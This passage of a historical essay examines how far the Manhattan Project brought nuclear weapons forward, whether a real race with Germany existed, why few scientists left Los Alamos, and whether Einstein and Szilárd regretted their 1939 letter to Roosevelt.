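The best reply is that the gamble would have become cheaper. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) that the cost of a technical advance falls exponentially with time, so an achievement that was once impossible becomes inevitable. He thinks the Manhattan Project cost so much mainly because its managers were in a hurry and paid for several methods at once. The history of centrifuges supports his point. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on them during the 1940s, but after the war small groups in the United States and the Soviet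 Union made them work with existing engineering techniques. According to Ord, they turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as the other ways of separating uranium.

Reactors would also have lowered the cost of a bomb. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* imagines a world where Hitler never took power. No government funds a crash programme, but scientists still build research reactors over several years, engineers look for ways to generate electricity with them, and military uses follow, as tanks followed the petrol engine. Such reactors also make plutonium, so a state that already had them would have had to spend much less to build a bomb.

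Even so, states that can build a bomb often choose not to. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz assessed what Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland would need to build one. The last three never built one. But one willing state would have been enough, and by 1941 four governments were already considering whether to build a bomb. It therefore seems very likely that someone would eventually have built one. This conclusion is based on falling costs and how rival states tend to behave, which don't tell us when it would have happened.

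### Having one by 1945

By Ord's count, the American government spent about $15 million in its first three years of work on uranium and more than a hundred times as much in the next three, with about half of the total spent in 1944 alone. The MAUD report had given officials a reason to spend the money, and the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

The bomb's $2 billion cost would have looked much larger in peacetime. American output in 1940, the last full year before the country entered the war, was about half the $200 billion that *Slow Boring* gives. The project would have cost nearly 2 percent of that year's output, for a weapon that nobody had shown to be possible.

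The date also depended on people and luck. Rhodes doubts that the United States could have built a bomb before the war ended without refugees from Europe. In the summer of 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, found that plutonium would start to react too early if one piece was fired at another, as in the uranium bomb. Its staff had to learn to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives instead, and they turned to British and refugee scientists for help. If they had failed, the United States would have had one bomb in August 1945 instead of several. Ord wonders whether the managers would have abandoned plutonium if they had known about the problem earlier.

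The bomb might also have come sooner. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, interviewed in Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, thinks the United States could have had one in the spring of 1944 if General Groves had kept working on centrifuges. He got the idea from Edward Teller, and his father-in-law had done the centrifuge calculations. Benford is certain that another six months would have solved the engineering problems. Centrifuges succeeded after the war, so this is possible, but the wartime teams had settled on poor designs, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to reconsider them.

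### Did the project bring the bomb forward by a decade?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, thinks the difference was much larger. In *Are you really in a race?*, he estimates that the scientists who called for and worked on the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward "by perhaps a decade". He argues that the United States would not have made such an effort without them, and would have found it harder to justify the expense after the war. He points to Soviet spying to explain why the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after Hiroshima.

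By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Ord and the National Security Archive both give that range, and the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years. Rhodes also says two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. These estimates are not all independent, since Ord relies partly on Rhodes. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can work out the figure, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. The spies also helped less with producing uranium-235 and plutonium, which took most of the effort.

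Without spies, then, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951. That is well under a decade after 1945, but the Soviet programme was a response to the American one. The Carnegie Corporation (1995), describing Holloway's research, reports that Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency just before the first American test. Hiroshima changed their minds. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have continued more slowly without the intelligence, but that without Hiroshima they would not have faced the same challenge.

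The American programme also held the Soviet one back. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which significantly hampered Soviet work. Without the Manhattan Project, Soviet physicists would have had less reason to hurry but might have found uranium more easily.

The other early nuclear powers give some idea of how long a programme took once a government was serious about it. The test dates are Ord's. The starting dates are approximate because governments often made several decisions.

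| State | Serious start | First test | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | about 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5–6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 5–6 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9–10 |

Gordin points out that no later state has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although all of them knew that it was possible. Britain also had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union had stolen detailed plans. So a first programme in peacetime would probably have taken at least as long as Britain's, unless the government behind it was as determined as Stalin's.

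Belfield is surely right that Congress would not have paid for a bomb project in 1946. But by the early 1950s the United States was spending more than a tenth of its output on defence, and could easily have spent another 0.4 percent on one. If some government had begun in earnest between 1948 and 1950 and taken three to six years, the first test would have come between 1951 and 1956, six to eleven years later than it did. Belfield's estimate of a decade's delay is believable but towards the long end of that range. Barak says only that the bomb would have come several years later.

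This estimate depends heavily on the assumed starting date and on nobody having run a crash programme during the war. It also requires removing Frisch, Peierls, the MAUD Committee, Oliphant and Lawrence from the history, as well as Szilárd. Removing the 1939 letter alone would probably have delayed the bomb by months.

After 1945, forecasters did badly even on the much easier question of when the Soviet Union would build a weapon that the United States already had. Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that another strong country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. The next month he said the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Szilárd's estimate was six years. The CIA's account of its own failure quotes a 1946 estimate that the Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 Robert Oppenheimer,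 the former head of Los Alamos, thought that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was "a bad guess".

According to Gordin, Groves was right about the obstacles to a Soviet bomb, including the uranium shortage and the ruined economy, but did not expect Stalin to force the country to overcome them. The government's determination changed the date of the bomb by years, and nobody can observe how determined governments would have been if the war or the Manhattan Project had never happened.

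### What would a delay have been worth?

Belfield hopes that a delay would have made nuclear weapons easier to control. He thinks postwar proposals for international control failed because the United States was not interested enough and Stalin was paranoid and distrustful. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. If the first bomb had come later, governments might have negotiated with his successors before anyone had a stockpile. They would also have negotiated without the belief that atomic bombs had just won a war, a belief he thinks intensified the arms race.

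This hope depends on timing that nobody could have arranged. A six-year delay would have put the first test in 1951, when Stalin was still in power, and the Soviet Union might have been the country to carry it out. Stalin's death would also have removed only one of the two obstacles that Belfield names. American officials would still have had to want control, and they might have wanted it less if they feared that the Soviet Union was about to test first.

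Barak expects that without the Manhattan Project, several countries would have built the bomb at around the same time. He does not say whether that would have been better or worse. Each government would have known that its rivals were close, with little time to reach an agreement and a strong temptation to strike first. But no country would have had a monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies wanted to create a balance of terror quickly because they feared that the West might start a preventive war. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not start one, so having one leader was less dangerous than those spies feared. This is a single case, though, and Stalin might have used a monopoly differently.

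A later bomb would also have arrived without Hiroshima as a warning. In July 1945 Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible such weapons were and so help prevent a nuclear war. Most of his colleagues feared it would set a precedent instead. Ord thinks both effects were probably real and cannot tell which was stronger.

The most certain benefit of a delay would have been in Japan. The bomb on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and the one on Nagasaki killed about 60 percent as many. Whether a longer war would have killed more depends on why Japan surrendered. Rhodes thinks the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August was decisive and the bombs gave the emperor an excuse to surrender. If he is right, the war would have ended at about the same time without them. Benford argues instead that an earlier bomb would have saved lives. He estimates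 that about a million people a month were dying in the last year of the war, mostly from starvation, and that a bomb on Germany in 1944 could have saved some 10 million lives. He made that estimate while writing a novel, and it assumes Germany would have surrendered soon after the attack.

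## Was there a race with Germany?

The Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by years because the people running it were in a hurry, many of them because of Germany. Until the middle of 1942 Germany was something of a rival. Its physicists were doing reactor experiments similar to the Americans' and were slightly ahead. Then, within two weeks, the two governments made opposite choices. On 4 June Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, met the physicists and let the uranium work continue as research into a source of energy. On 17 June Bush and Conant sent Roosevelt a plan to build plants for making bomb material, and he approved it.

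From then on the Americans were in a mistaken race, meaning a crash programme begun or continued because of a rival effort that does not exist or has been dropped. They did not learn that their race was mistaken until late 1944.

### What Germany had

At its largest, in 1942, the Uranverein had no more than about seventy scientists, and only about forty of them spent more than half their time on fission. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put its wartime budget at about 10 million marks. Germany spent two hundred times as much, 2 billion marks, on the V-2 rocket. They estimate that the V-2 was about as heavy a burden on the German economy as the $2 billion Manhattan Project was on the American one.

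Heisenberg's group concentrated on building a reactor, for which they needed heavy water as a moderator. By Plokhy's account, the first 150 litres arrived from Norway only in September 1941. In Leipzig, Heisenberg and the experimenter Robert Döpel arranged uranium and heavy water in alternate spherical layers around a neutron source. By April 1942 the assembly was emitting more neutrons than the source supplied, a sign that a large enough one might sustain a chain reaction. A chemical explosion had destroyed the apparatus by July, when Fermi's group reached the same stage. Fermi had a working reactor in December. The Germans never built one that worked, and their last attempt, at Haigerloch in south-western Germany in early 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction.

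Germany did hardly any work on a bomb itself. It had no laboratory like Los Alamos, made no plutonium and separated no useful quantity of uranium-235. Research groups under Army Ordnance, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute and the postal ministry competed for materials and withheld information from one another, and after 1942 the directors of nine institutes set their own aims. *Piles of piles* presents the contrast with the Manhattan Project as a lesson in organisation, since both countries had capable scientists.

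### The choices of 1942

The German advance into the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, and the army needed weapons it could use soon. According to the historian Mark Walker, Army Ordnance concluded that uranium research could not influence the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council. The handover took until July 1942.

The physicists lobbied to keep their funding and stay out of the front line. Heisenberg gave political leaders a talk with a diagram of an explosive chain reaction in pure uranium-235 or plutonium. He did not promise a weapon in time for the war, but he argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Heisenberg later recalled that large funds became available for the first time that spring, though they were large only by the standards of a physics institute.

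At the meeting in June, Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force asked how soon the Americans might have a bomb, and the physicists told him 1944. Speer nevertheless chose the rocket. He later wrote that a bomb would have taken all of Germany's productive resources and could not have been ready before 1947. In the summer of 1943 he released about 1,200 tons of uranium for ammunition, which he would hardly have done if he had expected to need it for reactors or bombs.

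Hitler seems to have accepted a choice that his officials had already made, without seeing a proposal he could reject, although popular accounts often say that he decided against the bomb himself. Army Ordnance had decided to give up the project before Speer's meeting, though the handover was not yet complete, and Speer decided the scale of the work that followed. Heisenberg said in a postwar interview that Hitler was told of the matter in passing about two weeks after the meeting, so that he would not become interested enough to order a great effort. Hitler agreed that it was better to drop it. He did sign a decree on 9 June, but it reorganised the Research Council under Hermann Göring. Popp and colleagues add that nobody ever asked the scientists for a study on which a decision about a bomb could be based.

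The German government's uranium experiments continued until the last weeks of the war, although the prospect of a wartime bomb had disappeared. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) says that the government dropped the project in 1942, which wrongly suggests that it abandoned the research.

### Cost, error or reluctance

After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, they argued about why they had not built a bomb, and historians still debate the explanations they gave.

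The simplest explanation for why Germany never made a full-scale effort to build a bomb is that the project looked too expensive and too slow. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the German scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to advise the government to employ 120,000 men on it. His judgement about timing was sound, since the United States, which had far more money and was not being bombed, did not test its first bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

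Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's actual costs to test whether Germany could have built a bomb at all. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, which rules out anything similar in wartime Germany. Plutonium was cheaper. The reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million, roughly half the cost of the V-2 program at the 1940 exchange rate. A natural-uranium reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, so three 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford made about 560 grams a day, enough for the 6.3 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb every eleven days. At the same output per megawatt, a single reactor of about 23 megawatts could have made enough for one such bomb a year.

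They conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. At that point Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need a new weapon.

Scientific mistakes also hindered the German project. Bothe's false result for graphite had left the Germans dependent on scarce heavy water. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg at first thought that a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235. He admitted that he had never worked the figure out because he did not believe anyone could obtain the pure isotope. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who had both worked on the American bomb, also concluded from the transcripts that he had never calculated it.

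Historians disagree about how much this ignorance matters. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) describes the German effort as a real weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. His later *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of news and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. It points out that Hahn reminded Heisenberg that Heisenberg had once told him very little uranium-235 would be enough. Popp and colleagues find the ignorance real and conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Part of the disagreement is over words. Walker agrees that the Nazi state made no industrial effort, but he thinks the scientists did as much as their resources allowed, which Popp and colleagues deny. Reed's review, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), lists poor coordination, low priority and limited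 resources among several reasons Germany did not build a bomb.

The most attractive explanation for Germany's failure to build a bomb is that its physicists were reluctant, but it is also the weakest. Weizsäcker proposed it when he heard about Hiroshima, saying that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Hahn immediately told him he did not believe it, and Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Heisenberg said he was glad at heart to have worked on a reactor and not a bomb. But in June, before the news, he told his guards that the German experiments were more advanced than the captured documents showed, and asked to discuss them with British and American scientists. He seems to have been proud of his progress.

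Even Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, thinks the cost of a bomb spared him the moral choice. If so, nobody knows what he would have done had the money been available. Individuals may well have been reluctant, but we don't need that reluctance to explain the decisions made by the army and Speer.

The German physicists also feared losing a race. Plokhy writes that by the autumn of 1941, Heisenberg no longer expected a German bomb before the end of the war and worried that the Americans would drop one on Germany. He visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen that September. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker later claimed that they had wanted physicists on both sides to refuse to build bombs. Walker thinks that Heisenberg was trying to learn how far the Americans had got.

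### What the Allies knew

The most direct warning to reach the United States came from inside Germany. In March 1941 Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist, left Berlin for New York with a message he had memorised from Fritz Houtermans, who was working on fission in a private Berlin laboratory. Houtermans said that a group of physicists under Heisenberg was working hard on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to delay it but might not be able to for long, and that the Americans should hurry. Reiche told Rudolf Ladenburg, a physicist at Princeton, who wrote to Briggs in April.

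The message exaggerated German work on a bomb, though no one in America could have known that. Its remark about Heisenberg is the best evidence of his reluctance from before Hiroshima, but it is second-hand. The message seems to have had little effect on Briggs, whose committee was still asking for modest sums that July.

The British had better sources. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports the writer Peter Watson's argument that British intelligence knew there would be no German bomb and failed to tell the Americans. A Norwegian at the heavy-water plant reported that by the summer of 1942 it was shipping to only two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. This suggested small experiments instead of a large reactor, but it didn't show whether Germany was working on a uranium-235 bomb, which does not require heavy water. The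 British still sent saboteurs to blow up the plant in early 1943, so they evidently thought the danger of a German bomb justified the risk of the raid.

American leaders were still afraid of a German bomb in the summer of 1943, when Speer released his uranium for ammunition. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein describes a June 1943 meeting at which Bush told Roosevelt that they did not really know how the Germans were doing and still feared being behind. That August the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, warned that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" of German atomic bombs. Harold Urey, one of the project's leading chemists, wanted Groves to warn the public of an atomic attack, but Groves ignored him.

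The Americans began looking for evidence in Europe at the end of 1943, when Groves sent an intelligence unit called Alsos to Italy behind the advancing armies. Two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told its officers that a German bomb would take at least ten years, according to the Nuclear Museum, but they had not worked with the Germans and could only guess. Alsos found much better evidence in Strasbourg late in 1944, in papers left behind by Weizsäcker, the physicist Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led Alsos's scientific work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He reached this conclusion in November, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

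Preston (2017) argues that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered, because each source gave them only fragments. They did lack complete certainty until Alsos captured the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945, but by December 1944 Groves and his superiors had good reason to think there was no race. On 15 March 1945 more than 600 American bombers destroyed the German uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Groves had asked for the raid to keep the plant from the Soviet army.

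### From Germany to Japan

Officials were discussing Japan as a target well before the German threat faded. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a meeting of the Military Policy Committee on 5 May 1943. Most members favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific, and one general suggested Tokyo. They wanted the bomb to land in deep water in case it failed to explode, and they thought the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was astonished when Arjun Makhijani, an engineer who campaigns on nuclear issues, showed him this fifty years later. He and his colleagues had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

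Striking Japan first could be consistent with a bomb meant to deter Germany, since a government can hold a weapon in reserve against one enemy while using it on another. But Makhijani (2025) goes too far in maintaining that there is no evidence of anyone considering Germany as a target after May 1943. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the work would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany, so the choice of target was not settled. Groves also recalled that on 30 December 1944, during the German counter-attack in Belgium, Roosevelt asked about using the bomb on Germany. In Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves promised him that they could do it, while in Wellerstein's version Groves explained that the bomb would not be ready until the summer. However, Groves told the story many years later, and neither his notes from the day nor the diary of Henry Stimson,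 the secretary of war, mentions targets.

By September 1944 Japan was the more likely target. That month Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might "after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese. Atomic Archive reprints the text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), which uses the British code name for the project.

The table sets what was happening in Germany beside the progress of the American work.

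| Date | Germany | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Speer continues uranium work as energy research | Roosevelt approves plants for bomb material |
| Summer 1943 | Speer releases uranium for ammunition | Officials fear that Germany may be ahead |
| Mid-1944 | Allies land in France | Workforce peaks |
| November–December 1944 | Goudsmit concludes that there is no German bomb | Second Hanford reactor starts; chemists begin extracting plutonium there |
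| January–February 1945 | Reactor work continues without success | Third Hanford reactor and the gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge start; Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | Work continues |
| July 1945 | | First test; Groves expects about a dozen bombs by the end of the year |

The project was therefore producing far more after the German threat faded than before, and work at Los Alamos had sped up too. Much of the increase came from construction begun in 1943. The expected completion date had been slipping. In June 1942 Bush and Conant forecast a bomb by early 1944. A year later Bush expected one in January 1945. By December 1944 Groves was correctly forecasting early August 1945.

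### Why so few scientists left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to resign when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to prevent a Nazi victory, and he was shocked because the Soviet Union was an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. He could not vouch for Groves's exact words after forty years, but Groves later said that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from the start.

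Rotblat stayed for another nine months because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, the Germans might still have found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that it was largely invented, but security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

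Rotblat asked other scientists why they had not done the same. Most often they said they were curious whether the theory would work and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

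This is one man's impression of his colleagues, and his own choice was bound to affect how he judged them. But Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, confirmed part of it. Asked in 1981 why he had not reconsidered after Germany's defeat, he replied, "I simply didn't think, okay?" Secrecy also made it harder to think. Groves told scientists only what their own work required, so most did not know that officials had discussed Japan in 1943, and they never heard Rotblat's reasons. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports far more discussion at the Chicago laboratory, where the main problems were already solved and the pace was slower. That discussion led to the Franck Report of June 1945, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan.

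### Was the project justified?

Many people think the United States was right to begin its bomb project, given the evidence available between 1939 and 1942. Belfield concedes this, while regretting how much sooner the project brought nuclear weapons. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had Heisenberg, controlled the Czech uranium mines, and was at war. The warnings contained little evidence, and Houtermans's was partly mistaken, but nobody in Washington could tell in 1941 whether Germany had started a serious programme in mid-1940, when it might still have succeeded. If it had, Hitler could have had a few bombs in 1944 while his enemies had none. Given that risk, the decision looks sound, even though the danger was later found to have been small.

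By the same reasoning, Roosevelt's advisers should have kept checking on Germany. In June 1942 they decided to build plants, but they had no intelligence unit in Europe until the end of 1943. Better intelligence might not have stopped the project, since Bush had told Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb might also help to decide the war. But they might have learned sooner that this was the only reason left to build one.

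Makhijani argues in his 2025 article that the government should have stopped in December 1944, when Germany had no bomb and was losing, and Hanford had not yet delivered any plutonium. Stopping then might have left room for a world without nuclear weapons. IEER's *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (2025), a summary from his institute, calls the choice to go on "a December 1944 decision". The documents show a less deliberate process. Groves gave Roosevelt a schedule on 30 December and recorded approval to begin military planning, but there is no sign that anyone at the meeting proposed stopping.

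Makhijani's hope for a world without nuclear weapons is doubtful too, because Soviet spies had already reported on the project and several governments knew that a bomb was possible. The bomb might also shorten the war with Japan, which was a serious reason to continue. But most of the scientists had come to Los Alamos for a different reason, and the new reason called for a new decision about how fast to work and whether to use the bomb on a country that had none.

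Officials had other reasons not to reopen the question. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Later that month the under secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was hesitating to use the bomb. Groves had heard of no one who was, and told him that backing out would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. According to Groves's record, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

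## Did the authors of the warning regret it?

After the war, the men behind the 1939 letter learned that Germany had never come close to building a bomb, and many writers report that the men wished they had kept quiet. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Einstein and Szilárd both described their involvement as the greatest mistake of their life, but the article quotes neither man. Einstein did call the letter a mistake once, in a private conversation in which he also justified it. The evidence that Szilárd ever called it a mistake is poor. What we know of Wigner and Teller suggests impatience more than regret.

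### Einstein

Szilárd's biographer William Lanouette reports in *Einstein and Szilard in Princeton* (2011) that when Einstein heard about Hiroshima he said, "Ach! The world is not ready for it." Szilárd visited him soon afterwards, and they discussed their meeting on Long Island six years earlier. As Szilárd remembered it, Einstein told him that "the ancient Chinese were right": nobody can foresee the results of what he does, so the only wise thing is to take no action at all. This may be Einstein's earliest expression of regret, but Szilárd did not write it down until April 1955, the month Einstein died, and it is a complaint about action in general more than about the letter.

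In the spring of 1946 Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he and Szilárd founded, and he warned the public about nuclear weapons on its behalf. That July the two men re-enacted the drafting of their 1939 letter to Roosevelt for a newsreel, on the back porch of Einstein's house. Einstein may have thought the film would help the cause, but he probably would not have agreed to it if he had been ashamed of the letter.

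Einstein's first published regret came in 1947, in a *Newsweek* article headlined "The Man Who Started It All". He said that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in producing an atomic bomb, he would have done nothing. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* quotes the ending as "never would have moved a finger", which means the same thing, and cites his 1950 book *Out of My Later Years*. A writer in *Time* uses the *Newsweek* remark to show that Einstein regretted the letter.

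In that remark, Einstein was only describing what he would have done if he had known that Germany would fail. Nobody could have told him that in August 1939, since Germany did not give up on a wartime bomb until 1942.

Einstein made his fullest statement in reply to a hostile question from Katsu Hara, a friend who edited the Japanese magazine *Kaizō*. Hara asked why he had helped to produce the bomb when he knew how destructive it would be. According to Live Science's *'Dreadful danger for all mankind'*, Hara published the answer in German and Japanese in 1952, and the physicist Herbert Jehle translated it into English the next year with Einstein's help. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, Einstein (1952) wrote that he had been well aware of the "dreadful danger for all mankind" if the experiments succeeded. He had signed the letter to Roosevelt because the Germans might be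 working on the same problem with a good chance of success, and he "did not see any other way out".

Einstein's account of his role is a defence, and some of it is inaccurate. He wrote that his part consisted of "a single act", but he signed two more letters in 1940 asking for faster work. Army investigators had decided that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilárd "very pro-German", and had advised against employing either man on secret work. According to Lanouette, Einstein vouched for Szilárd to the FBI that year, and Lanouette believes this led to the release of money for the Columbia experiments. Einstein also remembered the 1939 letter as stressing the need for large experiments to find out whether a bomb was possible. The letter did ask for faster experiments, but it presented bombs as the less certain result of a chain reaction.

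In the same statement, Einstein set out a stricter principle, which he did not apply to himself. He argued that campaigning against particular weapons was hopeless, because nations that expect war feel compelled to prepare the worst weapons they can to avoid falling behind. He thought only abolishing war would help, and that "nobody should allow himself to be forced into actions contrary to this goal". In 1939 he had felt forced to help one country prepare because another might get ahead. By his own rule he should have refused, though he conceded that the rule was harsh.

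The phrase "one great mistake" comes from a note by Linus Pauling, a chemist and peace campaigner who visited Einstein in Princeton in November 1954. Pauling wrote the note outside the house and later copied it into his diary. According to the note, as quoted by the Israeli site Madan, Einstein said he had made one great mistake in his life, when he signed the letter "recommending that atom bombs be made", but added that "there was some justification - the danger that the Germans would make them".

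Later writers dropped the second half of Einstein's remark. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History* quotes only the part about the mistake. Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) changes "one great mistake" to "the greatest mistake" of his life, and the Bulletin article attributes the sentiment to Szilárd as well. Pauling's note is good evidence because he made it within minutes, but it is second-hand, and it describes the letter as recommending that bombs be made, which the letter did not do. Either Einstein remembered it that way by then or Pauling shortened what he said.

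In 1955, the last year of his life, Einstein returned to the subject in a letter to Max von Laue, a German physicist he had known in Berlin. In an extract printed in The Rumpus' *Why We Created the Atomic Bomb* (2010), he wrote that he would not have taken part in "opening this Pandora's box" had he known that the fear of a German bomb was unjustified, because his "distrust of governments was not limited to Germany". He had made the same remark in *Newsweek* in 1947, but without explaining that, absent a German threat, he would not have trusted the United States with the weapon either.

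Today in Science History lists a better-known line, that Einstein should have become a watchmaker, as a misquotation. It cites Ralph Keyes, who investigated the origins of famous quotations and concluded that Einstein never said it.

In 1947, 1952 and 1955, Einstein said he signed the letter because he feared a German bomb, and in 1947 and 1955 he said he would not have signed it otherwise. He calls the letter a mistake only in Pauling's note, where he also mentions that fear.

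### Szilárd

The remark that sounds most like remorse is one Szilárd made on 2 December 1942, the day Fermi's reactor first ran. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), Lanouette says Szilárd stayed on the balcony with Fermi after the others had gone, shook his hand, congratulated him, and said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

Szilárd had feared a chain reaction for years. In March 1939, when he and Zinn looked for neutrons from uranium and the screen stayed dark, he was relieved that he would not have to worry about a bomb. Then Zinn noticed that they had not switched the screen on. Szilárd still worked to achieve a chain reaction because he thought the Germans were doing the same, and in December 1942 nobody in Chicago had reason to think otherwise. He went on to design three reactors for making plutonium.

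Szilárd began to doubt the bomb in 1944, but at first he did not oppose its use. Hargittai quotes him as arguing that governments would hardly agree to control atomic weapons unless someone had used them in the war and the public had grasped their power. Hargittai dates Szilárd's change of mind to after Germany's surrender in May 1945. Lanouette says the idea of shocking the world lasted only about a month. The memorandum Szilárd prepared for Roosevelt in March 1945 supports an earlier change, because it already suggested delaying the bomb's use. In July, Szilárd (1945) asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms.

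Szilárd came closest to wishing the bomb away in May 1945, after he failed to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Walking to the station, he thought the world might be much better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics. In that case, he thought, there would probably have been no atomic bomb and no danger of an arms race with Russia. This was partly a joke at Byrnes's expense, but it also implied that Szilárd's own physics had mattered to the bomb, which he did not usually deny. He later said he felt relieved when he heard about Hiroshima, because he could at last discuss the subject in public.

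In August 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* asked Szilárd whether his views had changed since 1945. He said they had not, except that he could now express them more clearly. He thought the great mistake had been to insist on unconditional surrender, which left the government thinking it had to choose between invading Japan and bombing its cities. If Germany had dropped atomic bombs on Rochester and Buffalo and then lost the war, he said, Americans would have hanged the Germans responsible. He believed that the United States, having bombed cities itself, could no longer argue that atomic weapons were too immoral to keep.

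Szilard's views had changed on one point. In 1945 he had told Byrnes that even a test would reveal the secret of the bomb. By 1960 he knew about the Soviet spies and thought that avoiding a test would have gained little time. He also said in his memoirs that secrecy would have done no good, because governments make policy only under pressure. But *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a newspaper report of August 1963, the year before he died, described him as still believing that the decision to use the bomb on Japan was wrong.

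When Szilárd discussed the letter in the memoirs he taped in 1960, he complained about what followed it. He called the long halt in American chain-reaction experiments that began in June 1939 "an incredible fact, in retrospect". He was just as bitter about a meeting in June 1940, when Briggs told his scientific advisers that he was dissolving their group. Briggs explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and got no chain reaction, Congress might ask why it had relied on people who were not American citizens of long standing. By Szilárd's account, the work stopped for six months.

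Szilárd also blamed secrecy for the delay. Harold Urey, who was working on isotope separation, had orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilárd how much uranium-235 he might obtain. So nobody in the American project could put the two halves of the problem together and tell the government that a bomb was practical, and the British did it first. Szilárd still regretted the delay, though he knew by the time he made this complaint that Germany had failed to build a bomb.

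### Wigner and Teller

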